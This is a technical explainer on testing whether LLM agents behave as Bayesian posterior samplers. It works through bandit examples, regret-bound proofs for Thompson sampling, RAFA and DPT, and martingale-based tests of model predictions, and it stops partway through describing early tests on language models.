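# Testing whether an LLM agent acts as a coherent posterior sampler

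## What does it mean for an agent to sample from its posterior?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. At each step, the program gives the model a task and a history, which is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far. It then reads an action from the model's reply, carries it out and adds the result to the history. In the simplest agents, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while the agent works, so the agent learns only from the text in its context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts this in-context learning with in-weights learning, in which training changes the model itself.

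Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a rule for choosing actions under uncertainty. It began in 1933 as a way to allocate patients in clinical trials. The agent draws one possible environment at random, with probabilities that reflect the evidence so far, and takes the action that would be best in that environment. Theorists have proved many results about how quickly the rule learns, and some now apply it to LLMs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models a reasoning agent as one that samples a single hypothesis about its opponent's strategy and then plays the best response to it. Part of the argument for this model is that developers already build such agents to "infer, then respond". That is suggestive, but an agent that always picks the most likely hypothesis, without sampling, also fits this description.

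### From prior to posterior

Write θ for a possible environment, a for an action and y for an observation. The prior p(θ) gives each possible environment a probability before any data arrive. The likelihood p(y | θ, a) is the probability of observing y after action a if θ is the true environment. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each environment given the history h:

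p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | θ, a₁) × … × p(yₙ | θ, aₙ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add to one". As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, point out, the product form assumes that outcomes are independent of one another once the environment and the actions are fixed. Averaging the likelihood over the posterior gives the predictive distribution, the probabilities for the next observation:

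p(y | h, a) = ∫ p(y | θ, a) p(θ | h) dθ

A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, can serve as an example. Each pull of an arm gives a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0), and each arm has its own fixed, unknown success rate. The prior on each rate is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and knowing one arm's rate would not help predict the other's.

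Arm A has given three successes and one failure. If its success rate is θ, the likelihood of that record is θ³(1 − θ). The prior is uniform, so the posterior density is proportional to this likelihood. Scaling it so that the area under the curve is one gives 20θ³(1 − θ), the Beta(4, 2) distribution. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each success adds one to the first parameter while each failure adds one to the second. Arm B, with one success and one failure, therefore has the posterior Beta(2, 2). A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β), which is also the predicted chance of success on the next pull.

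| Arm | Successes | Failures | Posterior | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 |

Arm A's raw success rate is 3/4. The prediction is lower because the prior still counts for something after only four pulls.

### One round of posterior sampling

With those two posteriors in hand, a round goes like this:

1. Draw one success rate for each arm from its posterior. Suppose the draws are 0.58 for A and 0.63 for B.
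2. Pick the arm with the higher draw, here B.
3. Pull it and observe the result. Suppose it fails.
4. Update the posterior of the arm just pulled. B moves from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(2, 3), and its predicted success rate falls from 1/2 to 2/5. A stays where it was.

The agent makes fresh draws in the next round. Each arm has the higher draw with probability equal to its posterior probability of being the better arm. The action frequency (how often the agent picks an action when it gets the same history many times) therefore equals the probability of being best, which is 5/7 for arm A here. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) defines the method by this equality and treats drawing and then optimising as a convenient way to carry it out.

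A greedy agent, by contrast, always picks the action with the highest predicted success rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with success rates of about 0.6 and 0.4, and a third action only a few times, with an estimated rate near 0.4. A greedy agent will probably never try the third action again, although it could well be the best. Posterior sampling picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it keeps testing the third, whose success rate is still uncertain, and drops the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

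The tutorial also warns against treating the draw as a plausible result of the next pull, when it is a plausible success rate. This mistake matters a great deal for language models because simulating outcomes comes naturally to them. Suppose an agent imagined one result per arm, chose the arm with the imagined success, and tossed a coin on ties. Even after unlimited data had fixed the rates at 2/3 and 1/2, it would still choose the worse arm 5 times in 12. A posterior sampler would have stopped choosing that arm by then, because the rates it draws would no longer vary.

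### Regret, and distances between distributions

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. Russo and Van Roy define it over T rounds as

Regret(T) = Σₜ [reward of the best action at t − reward of the chosen action at t]

Bayesian regret is the average of this sum over environments drawn from the prior, random rewards, and the agent's own randomness. Under the prior, the better of the bandit's two rates averages 2/3 and any given arm's rate averages 1/2, so the first round adds 1/6 to Bayesian regret. Because Bayesian regret is an average, an agent can have a low value and still do badly in an environment with low prior probability. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret that holds under stated assumptions. For posterior sampling, those assumptions include a correct posterior.

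Two measures show how far an agent's probabilities are from the ones it should have computed. The KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If a model gives arm A a 1/2 probability of success on its next pull when the correct probability is 2/3, the total variation distance is 1/6 and the KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.057.

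### Predicting, believing and acting

People who call an LLM agent "Bayesian" may mean that it predicts like a Bayesian, that it holds coherent beliefs, or that it acts by sampling from those beliefs. Predicting like a Bayesian doesn't guarantee that an agent holds coherent beliefs, and holding coherent beliefs doesn't guarantee that it acts by sampling from them.

The prediction claim has the longest history. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one underlying "concept" (a run of short biographies, say), so a model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is then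 an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and more examples shift the weight towards the right one. They proved that this works for an idealised model that fits its training distribution exactly, with documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states), and they reproduced in-context learning in small networks trained on synthetic data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. Their theory covers what a model predicts, but not how an agent should choose between two arms.

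Correct predictions for the next pull don't even determine the agent's beliefs. An agent whose posteriors are Beta(40, 20) for arm A and Beta(20, 20) for arm B predicts success rates of 2/3 and 1/2, the same as the original agent, but is far more certain of them. If it sampled from its posterior, it would pull B about one time in twenty, while the original agent would pull B two times in seven. The two agents' predictions differ only when they cover more than one pull. For example, the chance of two successes in a row on arm A is 0.476 under Beta(4, 2) and 0.448 under Beta(40, 20).

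Beliefs are coherent if a single probability model, updated by Bayes' rule, can represent them. They needn't be accurate. An agent that started from Beta(1, 9) on each arm, convinced that slot machines rarely pay, would now estimate arm A's chance of paying at 2/7. That estimate is coherent, even though it is a bad forecast judged by the uniform prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) likewise examines whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another over time, not whether they recover the true likelihood.

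One classical check on coherence is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent should accept at its own stated odds but that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the only two possible outcomes will pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. Filbry and colleagues looked for such bets in three models' forecasts of future events, with 30 scenarios per model. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4 31B. So whether a model has coherent beliefs may depend on how it is called. An agent that makes a fresh call each round, without its earlier estimates in the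 history, seems closer to the separate-conversation case.

An agent that holds exactly the right posteriors, Beta(4, 2) and Beta(2, 2), but pulls A every time is not a posterior sampler. Matching the right action frequency at this one history is not enough either, since a weighted coin could do that with no beliefs.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found such a gap in real models. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and trained linear classifiers to decode the model's estimate of that strategy from its internal activations. Playing the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This alone isn't evidence against posterior sampling, because a posterior sampler also earns less in the current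 round than a best response. In the bandit, its expected payoff on the next pull is 13/21, about 0.62, compared with 0.67 for always pulling A.

Their steering experiment is more informative. When they pushed the internal estimate towards a different opponent strategy, the model's action probabilities moved closer to the matching play in only around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss 20B stayed at about chance. These are open-weight models of moderate size, well behind the strongest of 2026, so the numbers may not hold for stronger models. Even so, a test of an agent's beliefs can't replace a test of its actions.

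### Posterior sampling is not the Bayes-optimal policy

A perfectly rational Bayesian would follow the Bayes-optimal policy rather than sample from its posterior. This policy maximises expected total reward over the whole horizon, given the prior, so it takes into account what the agent will learn from each action and how many rounds remain in which to use that information.

Suppose two pulls of the bandit remain. Pulling B first could raise its predicted rate to at most 3/5, which is still below A's 2/3, so the result could not change which arm is better for the last pull. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls A with certainty, while the posterior sampler still pulls B with probability 2/7. With two thousand pulls left, trying B early may well increase the expected total reward, but the sampler would pull B with the same probability because its calculation doesn't include the number of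 pulls left.

Repeated redrawing can also slow an agent down when a goal takes several steps to reach. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) calls Thompson sampling "myopic" and gives the example of an agent on a long chain of states. The Bayes-optimal policy picks a direction and follows it to the end of the chain. An agent that draws a new environment at every step can keep changing direction and take much longer. Drawing one environment and following its optimal policy for a whole episode avoids this problem.

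Researchers use posterior sampling, even though it is not optimal, because the optimal policy is so hard to compute. To find that policy, the agent has to plan over its own future beliefs as well as the states of the world. This problem is called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, and *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) describes it as intractable for most problems. Russo and Van Roy accordingly present Thompson sampling as a "heuristic". *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies Bayes-adaptive planning as "deliberate exploration" and posterior sampling as "probability matching".

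The distinction affects how to interpret a failed test. Training on many related tasks can bring a network close to the Bayes-optimal policy without any sampling step. The method in *VariBAD* (2019) closely matched Bayes-optimal performance in a small gridworld, in an experiment that plotted posterior sampling separately. An LLM agent whose action frequencies don't match its posterior might be confused, greedy, or planning ahead better than a posterior sampler does. In the last case, failing the test may not mean worse performance. Given the same prior and horizon, no policy has lower Bayesian regret than the Bayes-optimal one, so any upper bound on the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling also applies to the Bayes-optimal policy.

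## Which regret bounds assume posterior sampling, and what exactly do they assume?

Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for posterior sampling is a good place to start because its proof is short and uses the sampling assumption in a single, easy-to-find step.

### Russo and Van Roy's proof

The setting is a bandit with K arms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the results of repeated pulls are independent of one another, given the environment. The environment comes from a prior, and the agent computes its posterior from that same prior. Write A* for the best action in the true environment and Aₜ for the agent's action in round t. In this notation, posterior sampling's equality between action frequency (left) and probability of being best (right) is the matching identity:

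P(Aₜ = a | h) = P(A* = a | h) for every action a

The proof follows two quantities from round to round. One is the expected regret of the round. The other is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects the round to reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. Entropy measures that uncertainty: H(A*) = −Σ P(A* = a) ln P(A* = a), which is 0 when the agent is certain and ln K when all K actions are equally likely to be best. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as

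Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gain in round t)

If this ratio is small, the agent can expect to lose a lot in a round only when it also expects to learn a lot. The proof then has four steps:

1. Rewrite the regret of each round as √(Γₜ × information gain). This is just the definition rearranged.
2. Suppose Γₜ never exceeds some number Γ. Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total regret of at most √(Γ × T × total information gain).
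3. The agent can't learn more about A* than there was to learn, so the total information gain is at most H(A*). Regret is therefore at most √(Γ × H(A*) × T).
4. Show that Γₜ is at most K/2.

Steps 1 to 3 work for any rule that picks actions from the history plus independent randomness. Step 4 needs the matching identity. Without it, the expected regret of a round is

Σₐ P(A* = a | h) × E[reward of a | h, a is best] − Σₐ P(Aₜ = a | h) × E[reward of a | h]

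The two sums weight the actions differently, so it's hard to say anything general about the difference. Matching makes the weights equal, and the expression becomes

Σₐ P(A* = a | h) × (E[reward of a | h, a is best] − E[reward of a | h])

Regret now depends only on how far the news that an action is best would raise the agent's prediction for that same action. If the news would change the prediction a lot, then pulling that arm is also informative about which arm is best. The same substitution turns the information gain into an average of KL divergences between predictions with and without such news. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two means by the square root of half the KL divergence, connects the two expressions. Another use of Cauchy–Schwarz brings in the factor K. The result is

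Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ √(K × H(A*) × T / 2)

In the bandit from the previous section, arm A has three successes and one failure, and arm B has one of each. Learning that A is the better arm would raise its predicted success rate from 2/3 to 13/18, and learning that B is better would raise B's from 1/2 to 17/24. Weighting these increases by 5/7 and 2/7 gives an expected regret of about 0.099 for the next round. The expected information gain is about 0.022, so the information ratio is about 0.44, below the limit of 1 for two arms.

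Before the first round, each arm is equally likely to be the better one, so H(A*) is ln 2, or 0.693. The bound is then about 8.3 for 100 rounds and 26.3 for 1,000 rounds. An agent that tossed a coin every round would lose 1/6 per round on average, or 16.7 over 100 rounds and 167 over 1,000. For runs shorter than about 25 rounds, the bound is higher than the coin-tosser's average loss. If an agent gets only a dozen attempts at a task, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do better than coin-tossing, even if it is a perfect posterior sampler.

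Good prior knowledge lowers the bound. If one arm had a 90% prior probability of being the better one, the entropy would be 0.325 and the bound for 1,000 rounds would fall to 18.0. This entropy is computed from the prior that generates the environments, so an agent doesn't get a lower bound by being more confident than that prior.

### Right beliefs are not enough

A slightly different bandit shows why the sampling step matters. Suppose the agent knows that arm A gives a reward 60% of the time and has a uniform prior over arm B's reward rate. B has a 40% chance of being better, so H(A*) is 0.673 and the regret bound for 1,000 rounds is 25.9.

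A greedy agent with exactly the right posterior predicts 1/2 for B and pulls A. It learns nothing about B from this, so it keeps pulling A forever. B is better in 40% of cases, by an average of 0.2, so the agent's expected regret is 0.08 per round, or 80 over 1,000 rounds. This is three times the bound, even though the agent's beliefs are correct at every step. Its expected information gain is zero and its expected regret is positive, so its information ratio is infinite.

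Greedy choices can also have a low ratio. At the earlier history, where arms A and B are both partly explored, the greedy agent's ratio is about 0.16, lower than the posterior sampler's 0.44. So matching is sufficient for the bound but not necessary at every history. But matching keeps the ratio below K/2 at every history, including those where the greedy agent gets stuck.

Sampling from the wrong posterior can be nearly as bad. An agent that samples faithfully but starts from the pessimistic Beta(1, 9) prior on arm B gives B a probability of 0.4⁹, about 0.00026, of being better than A. In 77% of runs it never pulls B in 1,000 rounds, so its average loss is at least 61. This agent is coherent, and its action frequencies match its own beliefs. The theorem still doesn't cover it, because the right side of the matching identity uses the posterior computed from the true prior.

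### RAFA: from bandits to LLM agents

An LLM agent's actions usually change the situation it faces next, unlike pulls in a bandit. The standard model for such settings is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action moves the agent to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves regret bounds in MDPs for an LLM agent called RAFA.

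RAFA keeps its past states, actions and rewards in a memory buffer. At each step it prompts an LLM with the buffer to predict where various plans would lead, chooses the plan with the highest predicted long-run reward, takes only the first action of that plan, and plans again from the new state. It delays using new data. In the theoretical version, it plans from the old buffer until the new data have reduced the entropy of the posterior over environments by more than ln 2 (one bit).

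The central assumption, posterior alignment, is that the LLM's probabilities for the next state and reward equal the exact Bayesian predictive distribution for every possible buffer, state and action. It allows no error, even on histories the agent will never encounter.

Proposition 5.4 of the paper shows what follows from posterior alignment. Write V(s′) for an estimate of the value of the next state s′, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then

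r_LLM(s, a) + γ E_LLM[V(s′)] = average over θ from p(θ | h) of ( r_θ(s, a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] )

Planning with the LLM's predictions is the same as planning with the average of all possible environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. The basic version of RAFA is therefore not a posterior sampler, which would draw a single environment from the posterior and plan with that. In the bandit with a known arm, basic RAFA would behave like the greedy agent and never try B.

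Theorem 5.7 nevertheless gives the basic version a bound that can grow as slowly as √T:

Bayesian regret = O( [ (κ + 1) L √(E[H₀ − H_T]) √T + ε T + L E[H₀ − H_T] ] / (1 − γ) )

Here H₀ − H_T is the fall in the entropy of the posterior over environments during the run, L is a limit on the size of rewards and values, and ε is the planner's error. The ε term grows in proportion to T, so the √T rate holds only if ε is at most about 1/√T. The concentrability coefficient, κ, takes the place of exploration. It compares the LLM's squared prediction error on the states and actions that the best policy would reach with its error on the ones the agent visits. If κ is finite, an LLM that predicts well on the states and actions the agent visits will, roughly, also predict tolerably well on those the best policy would reach.

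In the known-arm bandit, the agent predicts A perfectly but may be badly wrong about B, which makes the ratio infinite. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of problem that posterior sampling is good at. The theorem also assumes a regularity condition, which limits how much less informative an observation can become while the posterior entropy falls by no more than one bit. Liu and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a class of linear MDPs with Gaussian priors.

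### RAFA with a sampling step

Two variants of RAFA remove κ from the bound. The first adds a bonus to the reward of actions that should be informative (Theorem 5.8) and still requires posterior alignment. The second replaces posterior alignment with a "posterior sampling mechanism" (Assumption 5.9), a procedure that takes the memory buffer and returns one possible environment. Given the buffer, the returned environment must be independent of the true one and have the same distribution as it. Theorem 5.10 then gives the earlier bound without the factor κ + 1.

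The proof uses the assumption much as Russo and Van Roy use matching. Given the buffer, the true and sampled environments have the same distribution, so the expected value of the best policy is the same in both. The proof therefore replaces the best policy's value in the true environment with its counterpart in the sampled one. This leaves the difference between the value of the agent's policy in the sampled environment and its value in the true one, which shrinks as data come in.

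The proof seems to have a gap, though. The agent keeps a single draw until the posterior entropy has fallen by one bit. In the known-arm bandit, the first draw puts B below A with probability 0.6, in which case the agent pulls A, learns nothing about B, and never draws again. Its average loss is at least 48 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T. The swap is valid over a stretch of rounds whose length doesn't depend on the draw, but here the length does depend on it. The guarantee seems to also require that the agent redraw on a schedule fixed in advance, such as every round or every episode of a set length.

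Liu and colleagues suggest building such a mechanism from an LLM with the bootstrap, which means picking entries from the memory buffer at random, with repeats allowed, and prompting the LLM with the resampled buffer. They note that the bootstrap distribution approaches the posterior as data accumulate, but posterior sampling matters most before then. If the agent has never tried B, every resampled buffer contains only pulls of A. An LLM that predicts well will give B a rate of 1/2 each time, and the agent will pick A each time. The agent will therefore never collect data about B, and more data about A won't change this.

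### The evidence that real models meet these assumptions

Liu and colleagues offer three experiments in support of a weaker claim, that LLMs estimate an environment more accurately when they get more feedback from it:

- GPT-4 played a 100-arm bandit in which one arm's reward revealed the index of the best arm. Its prompt contained records of earlier bandits with the same informative arm, and six examples were enough for it to find the best arm.
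- Llama 2 7B completed word pairs that followed a hidden rule, such as antonyms or countries and their capitals. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.
- GPT-3 predicted further values of a function from earlier ones, and the authors judged it a good forecaster.

We would expect all three results under posterior alignment, but almost any competent learner would also produce them. An agent that gave every observation half its proper weight would still improve with more data, and so would one with a badly wrong prior if it kept getting relevant data. None of the experiments compares the model's probabilities with an exact posterior or tests the sampling mechanism of Assumption 5.9.

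On Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, RAFA with GPT-4 solved 93% of problems. Tree of Thoughts, a search method without RAFA's learning from feedback, solved 81% at the same search width. In that experiment, RAFA updated its prompt after an unexpected reward, not after a measured fall in entropy. The result is good evidence that replanning with feedback helps, but little evidence that the theorem explains why. The models are also several generations old, so neither the successes nor the omissions settle anything about current ones.

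For posterior alignment itself, the paper mainly cites earlier theory of in-context learning, including the work of Xie and colleagues described in the previous section. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replace exact alignment with assumptions about pretraining, which adds an error term to the bound. One of these assumptions is that the training environments come from the same prior as the test environments, which nobody can verify for a general-purpose LLM.

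### Getting the sampler from the training procedure

There is one kind of model for which posterior sampling follows from the way it was trained. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a small network with the GPT-2 architecture that learns to name the best action. Training works like this:

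1. Draw an environment from a training distribution.
2. Generate a history of interactions with it.
3. Label the history with the action that is best in that environment. The designer knows the environment, so for a bandit this label is easy to compute.
4. Train the network to predict the label from the history, using log loss.

The network receives only the history, and environments with different labels can produce the same history. Log loss is lowest when the network's output equals the true proportions of the labels given that history. For example, take a two-armed bandit with uniform priors and the history "A: three successes, one failure; B: one success, one failure". A is the better arm in 5/7 of the training environments that produced this history. The network minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 5/7, for an average loss of about 0.60, compared with about 0.73 if it gave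 A a probability of 0.9. The ideal output is therefore P(A* = a | h), and an agent that samples its action from this output satisfies the matching identity without having to draw an environment or solve it.

Lee and colleagues state that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling under some conditions, and the derivation suggests what these must include. The network must reach the minimum of its loss on the histories that matter. The test environments must come from the training distribution, since that distribution serves as the prior. And the actions in the training histories must not give away the best arm. If an expert who knew that arm had chosen them, the network could learn to copy the expert's favourite arm instead of weighing the rewards. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a wider framework in which an algorithm collects the histories. In DPT's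 case, the ideal output doesn't depend on which algorithm that was, because such an algorithm picks its actions from the history alone, so the actions carry no further information about the environment.

Lee and colleagues list several sources of mismatch between training and testing. The test tasks probably differ from the training tasks, the agent may visit different states, and it collects its own histories at test time after training on histories that something else generated.

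Whether the agent is a posterior sampler also depends on how the program chooses an action from the network's output. Lee and colleagues sample from the network's probabilities when the agent learns by interaction, which makes it a posterior sampler. When the agent has only a fixed data set, they use the same network but take the most probable action, so the choice is deterministic.

DPT was trained on five-armed bandits with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and tested on 200 new tasks. When learning by interaction, it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms. With fixed data sets, it matched the Thompson sampling baseline and clearly beat an agent that picked the arm with the highest average reward so far. This is encouraging, but similar performance doesn't show that DPT chooses each arm with the same probability as Thompson sampling. The baseline is also only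 an approximate reference, because it used a Gaussian prior when the true prior was uniform.

None of this applies to a general-purpose LLM. Its pretraining text mostly records what people wrote and did, and rarely labels a history with the best action. Minimising log loss on such text gives the probability that a person would choose an action after a given history, not the probability that the action is best.

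### Guarantees that rest on something else

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) bounds regret against the best single action in hindsight, even if an adversary chose the rewards. It assumes that the people behind the training text chose better options more often, with some noise, and that the LLM learned to imitate them. Under these assumptions, the model resembles "follow the perturbed leader", an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's past total reward and picks the highest. The guarantee needs no prior over environments, so an agent could fail every test of posterior sampling and still have a regret guarantee of this kind. However, these assumptions are no safer than those behind posterior sampling, and the paper reports simple cases in which GPT-4's regret didn't shrink as such a guarantee requires.

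Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 represent the uncertainty in a statistical model separate from the LLM. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to propose candidates such as protein sequences, and fine-tunes it to propose each one with roughly its probability of being best. A Gaussian model outside the LLM computes the posterior. The theorem assumes that the rewards come from that model's prior, and adds a penalty for the distance between the LLM's proposals and the target distribution. Keeping the posterior outside the LLM lets researchers inspect the prior, but the prior may still be wrong. Menet and colleagues fit the prior's settings to the observed data, warn that this can produce overconfidence, and widen the prior to compensate.

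The regret proof in *LLINBO* (2025) for points that an LLM suggests also uses the posterior variance of a separate model. The proof in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) uses randomly sampled scores for the actions. Instead of exact matching, it requires only that, with at least some fixed probability, the agent picks an action whose shortfall is within a multiple of the remaining uncertainty about that action. By contrast, *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) has LLMs carry out every step, including an update "akin to an (approximate) posterior update", which is the kind of step that needs testing.

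### Six conditions inside one assumption

An agent can violate the matching identity in at least six ways, with different observable effects. The least obvious is reusing an old draw instead of sampling afresh each round, which an LLM agent can do even if no one fixes the random seed. If the program stores the model's written reasoning in the history, a guess from round 1 ("B is probably better") is still in the context in round 2, where the model may treat it as evidence. The first choice would then have the right frequencies across many runs, even though the agent stuck to its first guess within each run.

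The examples in the table use the bandit in which arm A is known to give a reward 60% of the time and arm B's reward probability has a uniform prior.

| Condition | Example of a violation | Observable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Right prior | The agent starts from Beta(1, 9) for arm B | Predictions are wrong before any data arrive: 1/10 for B's first pull, where 1/2 is correct. The error fades only if the agent keeps trying B. |
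| Right likelihood | The agent counts every result twice | The first prediction is right, but later ones move too far. After one success on B, the agent predicts 3/4, where 2/3 is correct. |
| Use of the whole history | The agent relies only on the last few pulls | Changing an older result has no effect on its predictions or choices. Its uncertainty stops shrinking, so it never stops exploring. |
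| A sample rather than an average | The agent picks the arm with the higher predicted rate | The same history produces the same action every time. The agent never tries B, although B has a 40% chance of being better. |
| Fresh randomness each round | The agent keeps its first draw, or reads its first guess back from the history | First choices are right across separate runs, but choices within a run repeat for too long. |
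| Correct optimisation given the sample | The agent picks the worse arm for its own sample one time in ten | The agent still picks the worse arm about 10% of the time after the data have settled which arm is better, so regret grows in proportion to T. |

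## Does simulating more data shift the model's predictions?

Some of the faults in the table above affect an agent's predictions before it chooses an arm. A researcher can look for them by having the language model simulate further results for an arm, adding those results to the history as if they were real, and checking whether the model's predictions drift. Simulated results carry no information about the arm, so they shouldn't change the predictions on average if the model treats every pull as a draw from one fixed but unknown success rate.

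### The martingale property

Consider pulls of a single arm, and write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Given the history h, the model predicts a success with probability p(1 | h). Now draw one result from that prediction, add it to the history and read off the new prediction. The martingale property requires the new predictions to average out to the old one:

p(1 | h) × p(1 | h, 1) + p(0 | h) × p(1 | h, 0) = p(1 | h)

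This follows from Bayes' rule. For a simulated result y, the rule gives

p(y | h) × p(θ | h, y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ | h)

Summing both sides over the two possible values of y leaves p(θ | h) on the right, because p(1 | θ) and p(0 | θ) add to one. The left side becomes the average of the updated posteriors, weighted by the model's predicted probability of each result. So the posterior doesn't move on average, and neither does the predicted success rate, which is the mean of θ under the posterior. Repeating the argument extends this to any number of simulated results.

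Arm A has a Beta(4, 2) posterior, which gives a predicted success probability of 2/3. A simulated success changes the posterior to Beta(5, 2) and the prediction to 5/7. A simulated failure changes them to Beta(4, 3) and 4/7. The average of the two new predictions, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3, the original prediction.

Another model might also start at 2/3 but move to 0.80 after a success and 0.55 after a failure. Its average prediction after one simulated pull would be 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.55, or about 0.717. The simulation would raise its prediction by five percentage points on average, with no new evidence.

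This model could still be coherent in a broad sense. If it believes that slot machines pay out more as they warm up, Bayes' rule allows it to give the next pull a 2/3 chance of success and the pull after that a 0.717 chance. The test therefore jointly checks that the predictions are consistent with each other and that the model treats the pulls as interchangeable. The distinction hardly matters for the regret bounds in the previous section, because they assume fixed success rates, so an agent that believes in warming machines has the wrong likelihood.

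### A weaker condition than exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if it has the same probability in any order. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if someone had drawn a success rate from a prior and then generated independent results at that rate. This is the standard Bayesian model of an arm. Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, so an LLM that clearly fails the test can't be using this Bayesian model with any prior.

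A pass doesn't establish exchangeability. For example, a predictor could start at 1/2 and move halfway towards 1 after each success and halfway towards 0 after each failure. From a prediction p, its average next prediction is p × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × p/2, which equals p, so it passes at every history. But it gives the sequence success, success, failure a probability of 3/64, and failure, success, success a probability of 5/64. The order matters because recent results affect the prediction more.

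*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) points out that the martingale property guarantees exchangeability only in the limit, as the number of observations grows. The limit isn't always reassuring either, because the halfway predictor's long simulated sequences all end in an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures, regardless of the real data. Testing whether order affects a model's choices requires reordering the history directly.

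### Recovering a posterior from simulated data

How far a model's predictions move in response to data shows how certain the model is. As the first section showed, an agent with the posterior Beta(4, 2) and one with the much more certain Beta(40, 20) make the same prediction for the next pull, a 2/3 chance of success. After one simulated success, the first agent's prediction rises to 0.714 and the second's only to 0.672.

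Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a general method on this idea, which they call predictive resampling. For an arm, it works as follows:

1. Draw a result from the model's prediction and add it to the history.
2. Repeat until the share of successes in the extended history has settled.
3. Record that share.
4. Go back to the real history and start again, many times over.

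The recorded shares differ from run to run. If the predictions come from a Bayesian model, a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the shares from long enough runs follow the posterior exactly. Arm A's predictions behave like an urn that starts with four white balls and two black ones, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of white balls settles at a different value each time, and those values follow a Beta(4, 2) distribution, with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the urn starts with forty white balls and twenty black ones, the mean is still 2/3, but the standard deviation is only 0.06.

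Fong and colleagues demonstrated the method on ten observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, where they could also compute the posterior exactly. In each run they extended the data with 1,000 simulated values, and the distribution of the resulting estimates nearly matched the exact posterior. They attribute uncertainty about a parameter to missing data, since anyone who had seen the whole population would know the parameter. So they apply the same procedure to predictors that have no stated prior or likelihood, and call the resulting distribution the martingale posterior. The martingale property ensures that each run settles on some value.

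This approach suits an LLM, which has no stated prior or likelihood. It also suggests that a language model could do posterior sampling by simulating a long sequence of results for each arm and pulling the arm with the higher final success rate. The agent in the first section that imagined a single result per arm was doing this with sequences of length one, which are mostly noise.

### The first tests on language models

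Falck and colleagues were the first to turn the property into tests for LLMs. They used three kinds of synthetic data:

- coin tosses with a success rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- short patient records in words, in which people with a fever had a 70% chance of having a made-up disease and people without one had a 30% chance

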